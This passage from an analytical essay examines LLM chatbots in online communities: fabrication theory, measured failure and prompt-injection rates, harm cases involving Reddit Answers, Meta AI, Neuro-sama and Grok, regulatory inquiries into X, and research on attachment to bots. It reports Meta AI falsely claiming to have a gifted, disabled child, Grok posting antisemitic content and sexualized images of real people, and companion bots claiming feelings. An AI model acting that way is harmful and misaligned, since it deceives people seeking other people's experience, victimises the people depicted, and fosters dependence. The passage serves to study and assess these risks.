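However, the model does not have to guess. Kalai and colleagues say that fabrication is inevitable only for base models. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never fabricate, though it would resemble Nightbot more than David. They say fabrication persists after further training largely because of the tests developers use. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, so a model would score higher by guessing.

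### From "no guarantee" to "uncontrollable"

It is tempting to conclude from these theorems that operators have no control over LLM bots. The argument runs as follows:

1. An LLM gives some probability to replies that its operator does not want.
2. No training, instruction or filter can guarantee that members will never see one.
3. An operator who cannot guarantee this does not control the bot.
4. Therefore the output of an LLM bot is uncontrollable.

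*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that a model which gives every string of text a positive probability must have a positive probability of fabricating. This is true but weak, because that probability could be so small that no member of the community ever sees a fabrication.

The claim that no guarantee exists is true in practice for a bot that can discuss anything, but false for a bot restricted to stored answers. The theorems support the claim less than they seem to, because each rules out only a particular kind of guarantee under particular assumptions. A simpler reason to accept the claim is that no developer has produced a guarantee for a bot that can discuss anything.

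The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is also the hardest to defend. By the same standard, nobody controls a car, since its brakes might fail. A more useful standard would be based on how often bad messages reach members, how serious they are and how quickly someone can correct them. Control then comes in degrees, and "not fully controllable" describes most LLM bots better than "uncontrollable". The argument does support the more modest conclusion that anyone who runs such a bot in a busy community should expect a bad message eventually and decide beforehand what to do about it.

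Communities already admit strangers who may lie or abuse people, and rely on moderators to deal with the consequences, so it would be unreasonable to require that a chatbot never fail. But bots differ from human members in ways that make their failures a special risk. A bot usually posts far more. The 46 people in BabyBot's channel averaged 124 messages each, and the bot posted about nine times as many, so at the same failure rate per message it would have failed about nine times as often as a typical participant. A member may remember a warning a month later, but a warning to a bot has no effect once it drops out of the prompt, unless the software stores it. Members may also take a bot's statement about the rules as official because the operator installed it. And while people make different mistakes, one model may run bots in thousands of communities, so a single flaw can appear in all of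 them.

### Measured failure rates in 2026

Failure rates have fallen a great deal since GPT-3, though not on every measure. Another objection is that this fall makes worries from that time out of date. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives failure rates for real ChatGPT conversations in which the models could search the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests of two models that the company introduced in ChatGPT in August 2026. The table combines some of these results with figures from the GPT-6 Astra report.

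| Type of failure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a major factual error, real conversations | GPT-4o: 20.6% | gpt-5-thinking: 4.8% |
| Unsafe messages in long simulated conversations about self-harm | GPT-5.5 Instant: 3.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 9.9% |
| Unsafe replies to difficult prompts about sexual content | GPT-5.5 Instant: 3.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 8.6% |
| At least one success in 15 attempts to redirect the model through text it reads | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

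Factual accuracy continued to improve after the period in the first row. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, and GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer still. However, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on self-harm and sexual content. OpenAI did not see more bad replies about self-harm when it tested the model with real users, and it has a separate safeguard against graphic sexual content. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across OpenAI's safety tests.

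Other developers' results are also uneven. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 fabricated much less than the previous Sonnet model but was slightly more susceptible to harmful instructions from an operator. Anthropic described the standard safety test results for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later and more capable model, as mixed compared with those for Mythos 5.

Most of these percentages are too high to use directly in the formula, because developers choose test prompts that previous models handled badly. An ordinary gardening server would see far lower rates of unsafe replies. The figures from real conversations are more suitable, although people ask ChatGPT different things from what they ask a character on Discord. At 4.8% per reply, a bot has about an even chance of making a major factual error within 14 replies. Cutting that rate by 60% would raise the number to about 36 replies, but a bot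 on a busy server could still send that many in minutes.

Chatbots are much better at resisting members who try to override the operator. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on OpenAI's tests of whether a model follows higher-priority instructions when a user tries to override them. That is about one failure in 10,000, the same rate as in the middle row of the earlier table, but here it applies only to deliberate attempts, which are a fraction of ordinary messages. Repeated attempts make a success more likely. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% in the test with 15 attempts per scenario, which the security company Gray Swan helped run, is what independent attempts would produce if each succeeded about 0.6% of the time.

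Some tests found no failures, but OpenAI warns that this does not show that a model will be reliable in other settings. By the formula, an operator would need about 30,000 replies in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a bot fails less than once in 10,000 replies. That is nearly as many messages as David's channel received during his whole event. The replies would also have to come from conversations like the community's own.

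## Harm from generated content in groups and public threads

Failure rates measure how often a bot posts something bad, but they don't identify who is harmed. In a shared space, the victim may be someone who never spoke to the bot. The people most at risk are those who act on a false answer, members who came to hear from other people, moderators who deal with the consequences, and anyone the bot insults or depicts. Most of the best-documented cases involve bots run by the platforms, because these reach the most people and attract reporters. These cases show what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens on an ordinary Discord server.

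### People who act on a false answer

Reddit Answers is an AI feature that answers questions by summarizing and quoting users' posts. In October 2025, the technology news site 404 Media reported that Reddit's app was suggesting these answers alongside a discussion in r/FamilyMedicine, a forum for doctors. One, about treating pain without opioids, began by quoting a user who took kratom, a plant extract with opioid-like effects. The US Food and Drug Administration warns people not to use kratom because of the risk of liver damage, seizures and addiction. Another, about heroin, mentioned addiction but also quoted a user who said the drug had saved their life.

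The quotations in these answers apparently came from real users, but the answers wrongly presented one person's account as a medical option. Readers of the original thread can also see the votes and replies, which may include a warning, but Reddit Answers showed the comment without them. Checking the answer against its source, a common remedy for fabrication, would not have helped, because the quotation matched the source.

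Reddit stopped showing suggested answers on sensitive topics beside discussions. 404 Media did not identify anyone who had followed the advice in those answers, so the case shows a risk of harm but no known injury.

Meta AI made a less dangerous mistake in a Boston-area Facebook group for swapping unwanted things. It offered a member a "gently used" Canon camera and an almost new air conditioner, neither of which existed. The member might have wasted a little time. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities and AI ethics, describes the incident in The Conversation and names settings where false information could be dangerous, such as an eating disorder helpline or legal advice for small businesses. Whether an error rate is tolerable therefore depends on the group.

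### Members who came to hear from people

Fiesler is more worried about what a community loses when a bot answers in place of a person. In April 2024, a parent in a private Facebook group asked whether anyone with a gifted, disabled child had experience with New York City's public schools. Meta AI claimed to have such a child and described a particular school. The Associated Press reported that when members challenged the bot, it apologized and said it was only a language model, with no experiences or children.

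According to a Meta help page that Fiesler quotes, the assistant replied when someone tagged it or when nobody answered a question within an hour. Group administrators could turn it off. Meta responded to the criticism by saying that the technology was new and, like all generative AI, might not always give the intended response, and that the company was improving it.

The one-hour rule probably made fabrication more likely, because questions that go unanswered are often about obscure facts. Fiesler's comparison of an LLM to autocomplete helps explain the personal tone. People in support groups usually answer a question by describing their own experience, so a model trained on millions of such posts will tend to do the same.

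Fiesler argues that people ask a group instead of a search engine because they want sympathy or want to hear from someone who has been through the same thing. She recalls Howard Rheingold's 1993 book about the WELL, an early online community. Rheingold asked its members about a tick on his baby's scalp and had solved the problem before the pediatrician's office called back. The speed struck him, but so did the security of knowing that real people were there. Research from Fiesler's own lab, on fat people's experiences online and on people who post about chronic illness, found that participants valued that security too. Fiesler has type 1 diabetes and follows groups where parents of newly diagnosed children ask for help. She thinks it would be "borderline cruel" for a bot there to claim that it had cared for a diabetic child.

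This research is good evidence of what members value, but it does not measure how a group changes once a bot starts answering. Fiesler's warning that bots could drastically undermine these benefits is therefore a prediction. One argument for the one-hour rule is that the parent might otherwise have received no answer, but Meta AI could have described the school without inventing a child.

Labeling the bot does not solve this problem. Since August 2, 2026, EU rules have required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Meta AI was already posting under its own name in 2024, so members could see that a machine had replied, but the parent still had no answer from another parent. A label matters more when a bot would otherwise pass for an ordinary member, because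 people who discover one such bot may start to doubt everyone else.

### Moderators and the cost of cleaning up

Facebook's administrators could turn the chatbot off. On Reddit, the complaint that led to 404 Media's report appeared in a forum about moderation, and one objection was that moderators could not turn off the suggested answers. They could remove a member's comment recommending kratom, but not a generated answer displayed beside the discussion. Moderators were therefore responsible for the forum's standards but had no control over material Reddit placed in it.

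Moderators were already struggling with AI-written posts from members. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 Reddit moderators, who worried that such posts would lower the quality of discussion, weaken social ties and be hard to detect. An official bot is easier to detect, but moderators may have less power over it. The interviews don't measure how much extra work members' AI-written posts or official bots cause.

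When the bot hosts the space, moderators can do even less. Neuro-sama is an animated character that plays games and talks with viewers on Twitch, with an LLM writing its speech. A programmer known as Vedal created and runs it. Within weeks of its first LLM streams in December 2022, the character told viewers that it was not sure it believed in the Holocaust. Vedal said he had strengthened its filters. On January 11, 2023, Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks for "hateful conduct". Twitch did not publicly identify the offending remark, so the Holocaust comment is only the most likely reason.

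Twitch treated the bot's words much as it would have treated a human streamer's, even though Vedal had neither written the remark nor wanted it. Such a rule gives operators a strong reason to improve their filters, but the two-week suspension also took a meeting place away from viewers who had done nothing wrong. The channel suffered no lasting damage and later became one of the most popular on Twitch.

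Twitch was separate from the bot's operator, Vedal, so it could take the bot off the air itself. Meta, Reddit and the group of companies behind Grok own the spaces where their bots appear, so if one of them is slow to act, only a regulator or a court can force it to.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered users in public threads on X with posts that praised Adolf Hitler and linked Jewish surnames to hatred of white people. It called itself "MechaHitler". At other users' request, it also wrote graphic scenes in which a Minnesota policy researcher was raped.

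xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text, and said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users. Four days later the company apologized and gave a fuller explanation. A software update had brought back old instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. These had led it to echo extremist posts. The update had been live for 16 hours.

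Somebody had written instructions that made posts of this general kind more likely, but nobody at xAI chose the word "MechaHitler" or could have predicted it. In that sense the posts were uncontrollable. The company's statement implies that it tightened its screening only afterward. Two months earlier, Grok had kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated threads, and xAI said then that someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorization. In both cases, one change altered the bot's behavior across a whole platform within hours.

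### Sexualized images of real people

In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Some of the photographs were of children. Grok posted the results publicly, so an altered picture could appear directly beneath the original, where the person's followers would see it. People could be targeted this way even if they never used Grok themselves.

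The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog. It estimated that Grok produced three million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8. LexisNexis (2026) described these as images of women and children, but the estimate also included men. The center took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period, used AI to help classify the sample, and scaled up the results. About 65% of the sample counted as sexualized, which gives three million. The sample included 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which gives about 23,000 such images overall.

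Because the sample is so large, sampling error could change the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The figure for children is less precise because it is based on just 101 images, and sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The center's definition matters more than its sampling. It counted realistic images of people in underwear, swimwear or other revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and situations. It did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so the three million include an unknown number of pictures that people made of themselves, that showed nobody real, or that were already revealing before Grok altered them. The New York Times's own, more cautious estimate was 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days, or 41% of the images Grok posted.

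People sometimes overstate these numbers when they repeat them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the middle of the range, not the minimum, and an image that is sexualized under the center's definition is not necessarily illegal. Even so, the harm does not depend on the exact number. If only 1% of the three million images showed a real person without their consent, that would be 30,000 images.

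X first limited image requests on the public account to paying subscribers, on January 9. By January 15, X said it had put measures in place to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people, according to Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualized images even when users said the people shown had not consented. Reuters' reporters tested the private chatbot in January and got such images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round. They reported that the public account was producing far fewer of them than before.

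Images were deleted more slowly than they were generated. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that 29% of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still available on X on January 15.

### The inquiries and lawsuits

Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, 2026, into whether X had broken the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect people in the UK from illegal content. The Act applies partly because Grok posts in public. *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a briefing by the law firm Katten, explains that the law treats AI-generated content shared on a social platform as user content, just like a post by a person. Some chatbots that talk only to their own user fall outside the Act. On February 3, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, leaving X as the target. Ofcom then planned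 to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that on October 14 Ofcom set aside the duties on children's access to harmful content, without ruling on them, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts without verified ages could see pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed it. If Ofcom finds against X, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

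The EU's inquiry began on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to look for serious risks in their own services and reduce them. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the inquiry covers whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether it sent the Commission the required report before adding them. On December 3, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open.

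In the United States, AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported in November that two Democratic attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes xAI's own suit against a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he broke its terms of service by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. It wants damages and a permanent ban on his using its products. The suit is thought to be the first by an AI company against a user over something its own system produced.

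| Action | Target | Main issue | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom investigation | X | Whether X met its duties on illegal content | Open; no provisional finding by the October update |
| European Commission investigation | X | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Open in December 2026 |
| Two attorneys general's suits | Several Musk companies | Sexualized images and the "spicy mode" | Reported November 23, 2026 |
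| London High Court claim | xAI | Whether a developer answers for what its users make | Before the court in July 2026 |
| xAI's suit | One user | Whether he broke the terms of service | Filed July 14, 2026 |

### Output nobody could control, or output the operator allowed

X says the user is responsible. In early January, its safety account said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Consistent with this, xAI says in its lawsuit that the man deliberately worked around Grok's safeguards, which would make the company a victim of misuse.

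Vergnolle argues that the safeguards "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter. She also points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Her article is an opinion piece, and some of its evidence consists of allegations in lawsuits. Still, the missing risk assessment makes it hard for X to argue that it saw the danger and did what it could.

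Vergnolle's explanation fits the evidence better for most of the images. By the two estimates, between 41% and 65% of the pictures Grok posted were sexualized. The share would probably have been small if these images had slipped past good safeguards, and anyone testing the feature would have noticed so many within an hour. Output on the public account also fell sharply once X restricted it, about two weeks after the surge began, and X could have imposed those restrictions before releasing the feature.

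The strongest argument for X is that no safeguard is perfect and some users will work hard to defeat one. If that happened in the South Carolina case, the output may fairly count as uncontrollable. The argument does not cover the 45 images the private chatbot produced in 55 attempts, because the reporters were not bypassing safeguards when they openly said that the subjects had not consented. A person who asks for an illegal image and a company whose product readily supplies it can both be at fault.

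There is less reason to think that xAI knowingly accepted the antisemitic posts. It was responsible for releasing an update with the instructions that led to them and without adequate screening, but it did not want the posts, withdrew the instructions within a day and explained what had gone wrong.

Of the two laws behind the inquiries, Britain's Online Safety Act requires proportionate measures, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires an honest assessment of risks and action to reduce them. Neither requires a guarantee that nothing bad will appear. Regulators can therefore find X in breach without proving that it wanted the images, and they could clear it even though some got through.

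A new EU ban, which lawmakers agreed on in May 2026 after the outcry over Grok, addresses the question more directly, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). It covers systems intended to make sexual images of people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that it also covers systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. A rare image that slips past good safeguards should therefore not make a general chatbot illegal, but a chatbot that produces such images whenever somebody asks would probably violate the ban. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, too late to apply to what Grok posted in January.

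The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services. Its draft guidelines on how the ban applies are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

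*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited "nudifier" websites, which undress people in photographs, were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but the article also shows why the test of adequate safety measures is hard to apply. The sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming that the person in the picture has consented. To avoid using a real person's photograph without permission, Mantzarlis tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of someone who did not exist. None refused it because of its content, but they might still have refused a photograph of a real person who had not consented. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process pictures or legal protection for tests with real photographs donated for the purpose.

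## What attachment to a chatbot is, and when it is unwanted

Attachment is harder to judge than content. Hardly anyone wants a fake nude picture or bad advice about heroin, but many people who are fond of a chatbot are glad of it. Researchers also use overlapping terms for bonds, needs and habits, only some of which are harmful.

### Bonds, needs and habits

Attachment to a chatbot is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to the bot and feels distress at losing it. Psychologists developed the idea by studying infants and their caregivers, and later applied it to adults. *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships* (Yang and Oshio, 2025) lists three things people do with an attachment figure: stay close to it, turn to it for comfort when upset, and treat it as a secure base from which to explore the world.

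A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a performer or character who does not know the person, such as a viewer's bond with a newsreader. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, argue that this idea does not fully describe bonds with chatbots, because a chatbot answers, adapts to the user and may remember earlier conversations. The idea fits better in a crowded livestream, where most viewers never get a reply.

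Emotional dependence is relying on the bot for emotional support and finding it hard to cut back, even when the reliance does harm. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, apply the term "problematic use" to chatbot use that someone struggles to control and that disrupts the rest of their life. Such use need not involve any feeling for the bot. Reliance for information means only going to the bot for facts, advice or decisions, and its main danger is believing a wrong answer.

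Each of these could occur separately on the gardening server with its bot, Moss. One member chats with Moss most evenings and would be sad if it closed, but when her father falls ill she phones her sister. She is attached without being dependent. Another member can't calm down after an argument until he has typed it out to a chatbot, and any chatbot will do, so he is dependent on chatbots but not attached to Moss. A student feels nothing for Moss, but her use is problematic because she stays up until four trying to make it say ridiculous things and has begun to miss classes. A retired man relies on Moss before every pruning cut but would happily switch to a book. Someone else never writes to Moss but reads its exchanges with other people and feels he knows it. This is a parasocial relationship, though a weak one if he would hardly notice Moss's disappearance.

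Some evidence suggests that people can become more attached to a chatbot without becoming more dependent on it. Suh and colleagues followed up a 2024 experiment in which 89 people talked to a chatbot about stress, personal struggles and similar matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. Their attachment rose but their reported dependence did not, although five weeks may be too short for dependence to develop.

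Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, also separate dependence from its consequences. They define "overreliance" as emotional reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, and "relational harm" as the bad effects of the relationship. They hold that either can occur without the other. They studied 114 conversations donated by adult users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, and found behavior related to overreliance in 72 (63.2%) and visible harm in 12 (10.5%). A single instance of the behavior was enough to count a conversation, and only 9.8% of the users' turns contained one, so the 63.2% figure does not mean that most of these users were overreliant. The harm figure may be too low, because users don't mention every harm in their chats.

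### What the scales measure

Psychologists usually measure attachment to AI and dependence on it by asking people how much they agree with a list of statements. Yang and Oshio developed a scale for bonds with AI, as did Chen and colleagues. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues translated the LLM-D12, which measures practical and social dependence separately, in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version* (2026). Suh and colleagues adapted the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026) introduces a scale for romantic love.

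| Scale | Statements | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale | 7 | Craving for an AI's affection, or discomfort with closeness to it (separate scores) |
| Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory | 20 | A bond that feels real, with confiding, romance and distress at separation |
| LLM-D12 | 12 | Dependence for tasks and decisions, or for company (separate scores) |
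| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Use that is hard to control and disrupts sleep and other tasks |

The name of a scale can overstate what its statements measure. In a pilot study of 56 people in China, Yang and Oshio reported that 77% used AI as a "safe haven", meaning a source of comfort in distress. They counted anyone who gave either of two answers. 42 people counted on AI for advice, but only 11 wanted to be with it when they felt upset, so the figure mostly reflects reliance on AI for information. Their figure of 75% for a "secure base" cannot be right as reported, because only 16% and 39% of people gave the two answers it combines, which is at most 55% in total.

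The scales also overlap. Distress at separation counts toward the bond in Chen and colleagues' inventory, but toward emotional dependence in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The original Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale includes a statement about anxiety and irritability when ChatGPT is unavailable. Suh and colleagues left it out because it duplicated one on a dependence scale in the same survey. If two scales share a statement, their scores will tend to rise together even when the underlying problems are unrelated. Suh and colleagues also added a statement about becoming "fully absorbed", which could equally describe harmless enjoyment, such as reading a good novel.

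Time spent with a chatbot is a poor substitute for any of these scales. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026), people who used an LLM several times a day scored higher on practical dependence than people who used one less than once a day, but no higher on social dependence. Chen and colleagues found that the strength of a person's bond correlated more strongly with the share of their conversations that were emotional (0.44) than with their daily hours of use (0.27).

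### How people come to bond with a bot

One proposed cause of attachment is that chatbots mirror a user's mood. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 30,000 conversations that people had posted as screenshots in Reddit forums about companion apps, and found that the chatbots' replies closely followed the users' emotions. Between people, this kind of matching helps to build trust and intimacy. LLMs readily produce it because a sympathetic reply is a likely continuation of a sad message. But the study does not establish that mirroring caused anyone's attachment, and its sample may not be typical, since people tend to post exchanges that struck them as unusual.

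*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that people valued chatbots' constant availability, anonymity, freedom from judgment and not having to burden a friend. A community bot offers less of this because, although it may answer at any hour without judging anyone, other members can read the conversation and judge it.

A chatbot that remembers past conversations can share a history with the person who bonds with it. Chen and colleagues interviewed 52 people in China who used chatbots for more than practical help, and 33 described reacting badly when a bot became unavailable or lost its memory. Some spoke of profound grief. David could offer little shared history because his prompt held only five rounds of conversation. In a group, however, members can remember the history themselves, as the players did when they kept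 bringing up Gustav Weiz.

People also need a stable character to bond with. *Entertainers Between Real and Virtual* (2025) discusses VTubers, streamers who perform as animated characters, usually with a human behind them. It cites earlier research that linked an incoherent identity to a weaker sense of the streamer's presence, and a stronger sense of presence is associated with parasocial bonds.

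Finally, a bot may claim to have feelings. In a review of earlier work, Huang and colleagues warn that users who believe a chatbot has emotional needs can feel obliged to meet them. A few of Chen and colleagues' interviewees felt guilty about neglecting their AI or tried to comfort it. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought the chatbot shared their emotions were more emotionally dependent at the end. This is a correlation, and dependence may equally have led people to see emotions in the chatbot.

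Telling people that the bot is a program may not prevent any of this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human-like design, such as a name or emotional language, from anthropomorphism, in which the user attributes a mind to the system. An operator can remove the design features, but people may still respond to fluent language as if there were a mind behind it. Some of Chen and colleagues' interviewees spoke of their AI as conscious while acknowledging that it ran on data. They considered the bond real because of their own feelings, whether or not the AI had any.

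### Unwanted by whom?

Sun and colleagues did not say who would object to the attachment they warned about. It could be the attached person on reflection, the operator, the other members, or outside observers such as researchers and regulators. Three cases help in choosing between them:

- A fan knows that her favorite character is a program, enjoys it, and has a full life otherwise.
- A member of a server gradually stops seeing his human friends and spends his evenings with the bot.
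- A company sells extra time with a character and earns most from customers who cannot stay away.

The attached person has the best claim to decide whether the attachment is unwanted. The fan wants her bond, and nobody has shown that she is mistaken. The withdrawn member may say he wants his too, but his answer is less reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), emotional dependence involves self-deception as well as craving and submission. The judgment that matters is the one he would make if he saw clearly what he had given up. He might still prefer the bot, especially if his friends treated him badly. The company's customers have little to complain about if they understand what they are buying and can stop, but those who have tried to stop and failed have more reason to complain.

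The operator's wishes are a poor guide to whether an attachment is bad for a member. Sun and colleagues were pleased that some members felt Catherine behaved like a friend, and the company would regard the withdrawn member as a loyal customer. Some operators don't want such bonds. The volunteers who run a small server, for example, may feel unable to look after a distressed member. That is a good reason to change or remove the bot, but it does not show that the attachment is bad for the member.

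Other members may be the first to notice that someone has withdrawn, and they lose his companionship. They may also object if the fan's conversations with the character crowd everyone else out of a channel. That complaint is reasonable, and moderators can handle it as they would any other hobby that takes over a channel. Distaste for people who are fond of a machine is a weaker reason to object. Members can also fairly object that the company is using their meeting place to find customers.

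Outside observers can spot patterns that nobody inside a community sees, such as a company's income depending on people who have tried to quit. But outsiders also easily mistake fondness for illness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with LLMs, has coding rules against treating gratitude, a single moment of feeling understood, or even the disclosure of trauma as attachment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less careful. To support its claim that some users have or risk a pathological dependence, it cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment, but someone who is merely fond of a chatbot might show those signs too.

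Role-play makes it even harder for an observer to judge a user's state of mind. Nguyen and colleagues set aside 41 of their 155 transcripts because these contained only storytelling, which may not reflect what the user really thinks or feels. A moderator would have the same difficulty with the player who told Catherine he was an orphan.

The most defensible view is that attachment is unwanted when the person would reject it after informed reflection. Other people's opinions can help show what the person would decide, particularly when he keeps trying to cut back or is losing things he values. By this standard, the fan's attachment is fine and the withdrawn member's probably is not. The company's profit is a good reason not to take its word about its customers' welfare, but it does not make their attachment unwanted.

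### The fans of Neuro-sama

Most research on attachment concerns private conversations. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a bond that a whole group shares. It covers fans of Neuro-sama, the AI character that Vedal runs on Twitch. Ye and colleagues surveyed 334 fans, interviewed 12, and collected chat from eight ordinary streams and, for comparison, from two human VTubers with similar shows.

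Of the survey respondents, 99% liked Neuro-sama and 98% found the streams comforting. When asked what first attracted them, 92% rated the playful interaction between the community and the AI as important, and 90% said the same of the unpredictable atmosphere. Fans knew they were watching an AI. Respondents could choose several descriptions of their relationship with the character, and 72% chose a technical project by a talented developer, 70% a virtual friend, and 69% a digital daughter who needed care.

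These figures come from devoted fans. Ye and colleagues recruited through fan groups, social media and personal contacts, and offered three Neuro-sama plush toys as prizes. More than three-quarters of the respondents watched at least three times a week. People who had tried the streams and disliked them, or who were once attached but had left, were unlikely to take part, so the near-universal fondness in this sample is weak evidence of how viewers in general feel.

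Fondness is also different from attachment. The survey measured liking with the statement "I like Neuro-sama as a 'streamer'" and comfort with a statement about feeling relaxed while watching. Many people could agree with both about a favorite cooking show. The statement closest to attachment was about feeling a little sad or sympathetic when the character ran into trouble, and just over half of respondents agreed with it. The survey did not cover whether fans could cut back, saw less of their friends, or would grieve if the channel closed.

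The chat logs are better evidence of what fans do. Questions and commands made up 26% of messages to Neuro-sama, the largest category, whereas simple reactions dominated the human streamers' chats. Viewers can also pay to have a message highlighted. An LLM sorted these paid messages by purpose, and its labels matched a researcher's in all 50 cases checked. It classified 85% of those sent to Neuro-sama as attempts to steer the show, for example with a new question or an instruction. More than half of those sent to the human streamers were reactions to something the streamer had already said or done.

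Neuro-sama's viewers sent 838 paid messages in 20.6 hours, or about 41 an hour, compared with about 12 an hour for each of the human streamers. Viewers used these messages to change the direction of the show, yet when the survey asked paying fans for their main reasons, 81% chose affection for the character and 77% chose support for Vedal. The two findings are compatible, since fans may show affection by asking the character questions. Vedal therefore earns money from the fans' bond with the character, as the company in the third case does from its users' bond, but nothing in the study suggests that his income depends on people who want to stop.

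### Whether a group weakens or strengthens a bond

A group could weaken a member's attachment to a chatbot by making it public and shared. Other members can tease someone who takes the bot too seriously. The bot also replies less to each person. Neuro-sama's chat received nearly 27,000 messages an hour, so hardly any viewer could have had a sustained conversation with the character. Regulars instead get the company of other fans, who would still be there if the bot were shut down.

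But a group can also reward devotion. Neuro-sama's fans call themselves "The Swarm", after a story in which the character planned to take over the world with drones, and 34% of respondents named this as the community's most important running joke. During a birthday stream for Evil Neuro, a second AI character on the channel, many viewers felt it was getting less than its fair share. Some became its protectors, and unlike a person with a private companion, they had others to defend it with. One fan said this event was when they became "a firm member of the swarm".

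How a community affects a person's attachment to a chatbot probably depends on its norms. Huang and colleagues found that people replying on Reddit sometimes treated emotional support from AI as legitimate and sometimes challenged it. Chu and colleagues cite earlier work in which forums for companion apps made such attachments seem normal and turned the bots' failures into entertainment.

None of these studies compared the same bot in a group and in private, so how a group affects attachment remains an open question. The most likely answer is that a group makes the bond less exclusive but harder to give up. A fan who talks to other fans every night is less isolated than someone alone with an app, but if she decides she is too attached, leaving the bot may mean leaving her friends. The group's protection against isolation also disappears once her conversation with the bot moves to private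 messages.

### Whether the two risks share a cause

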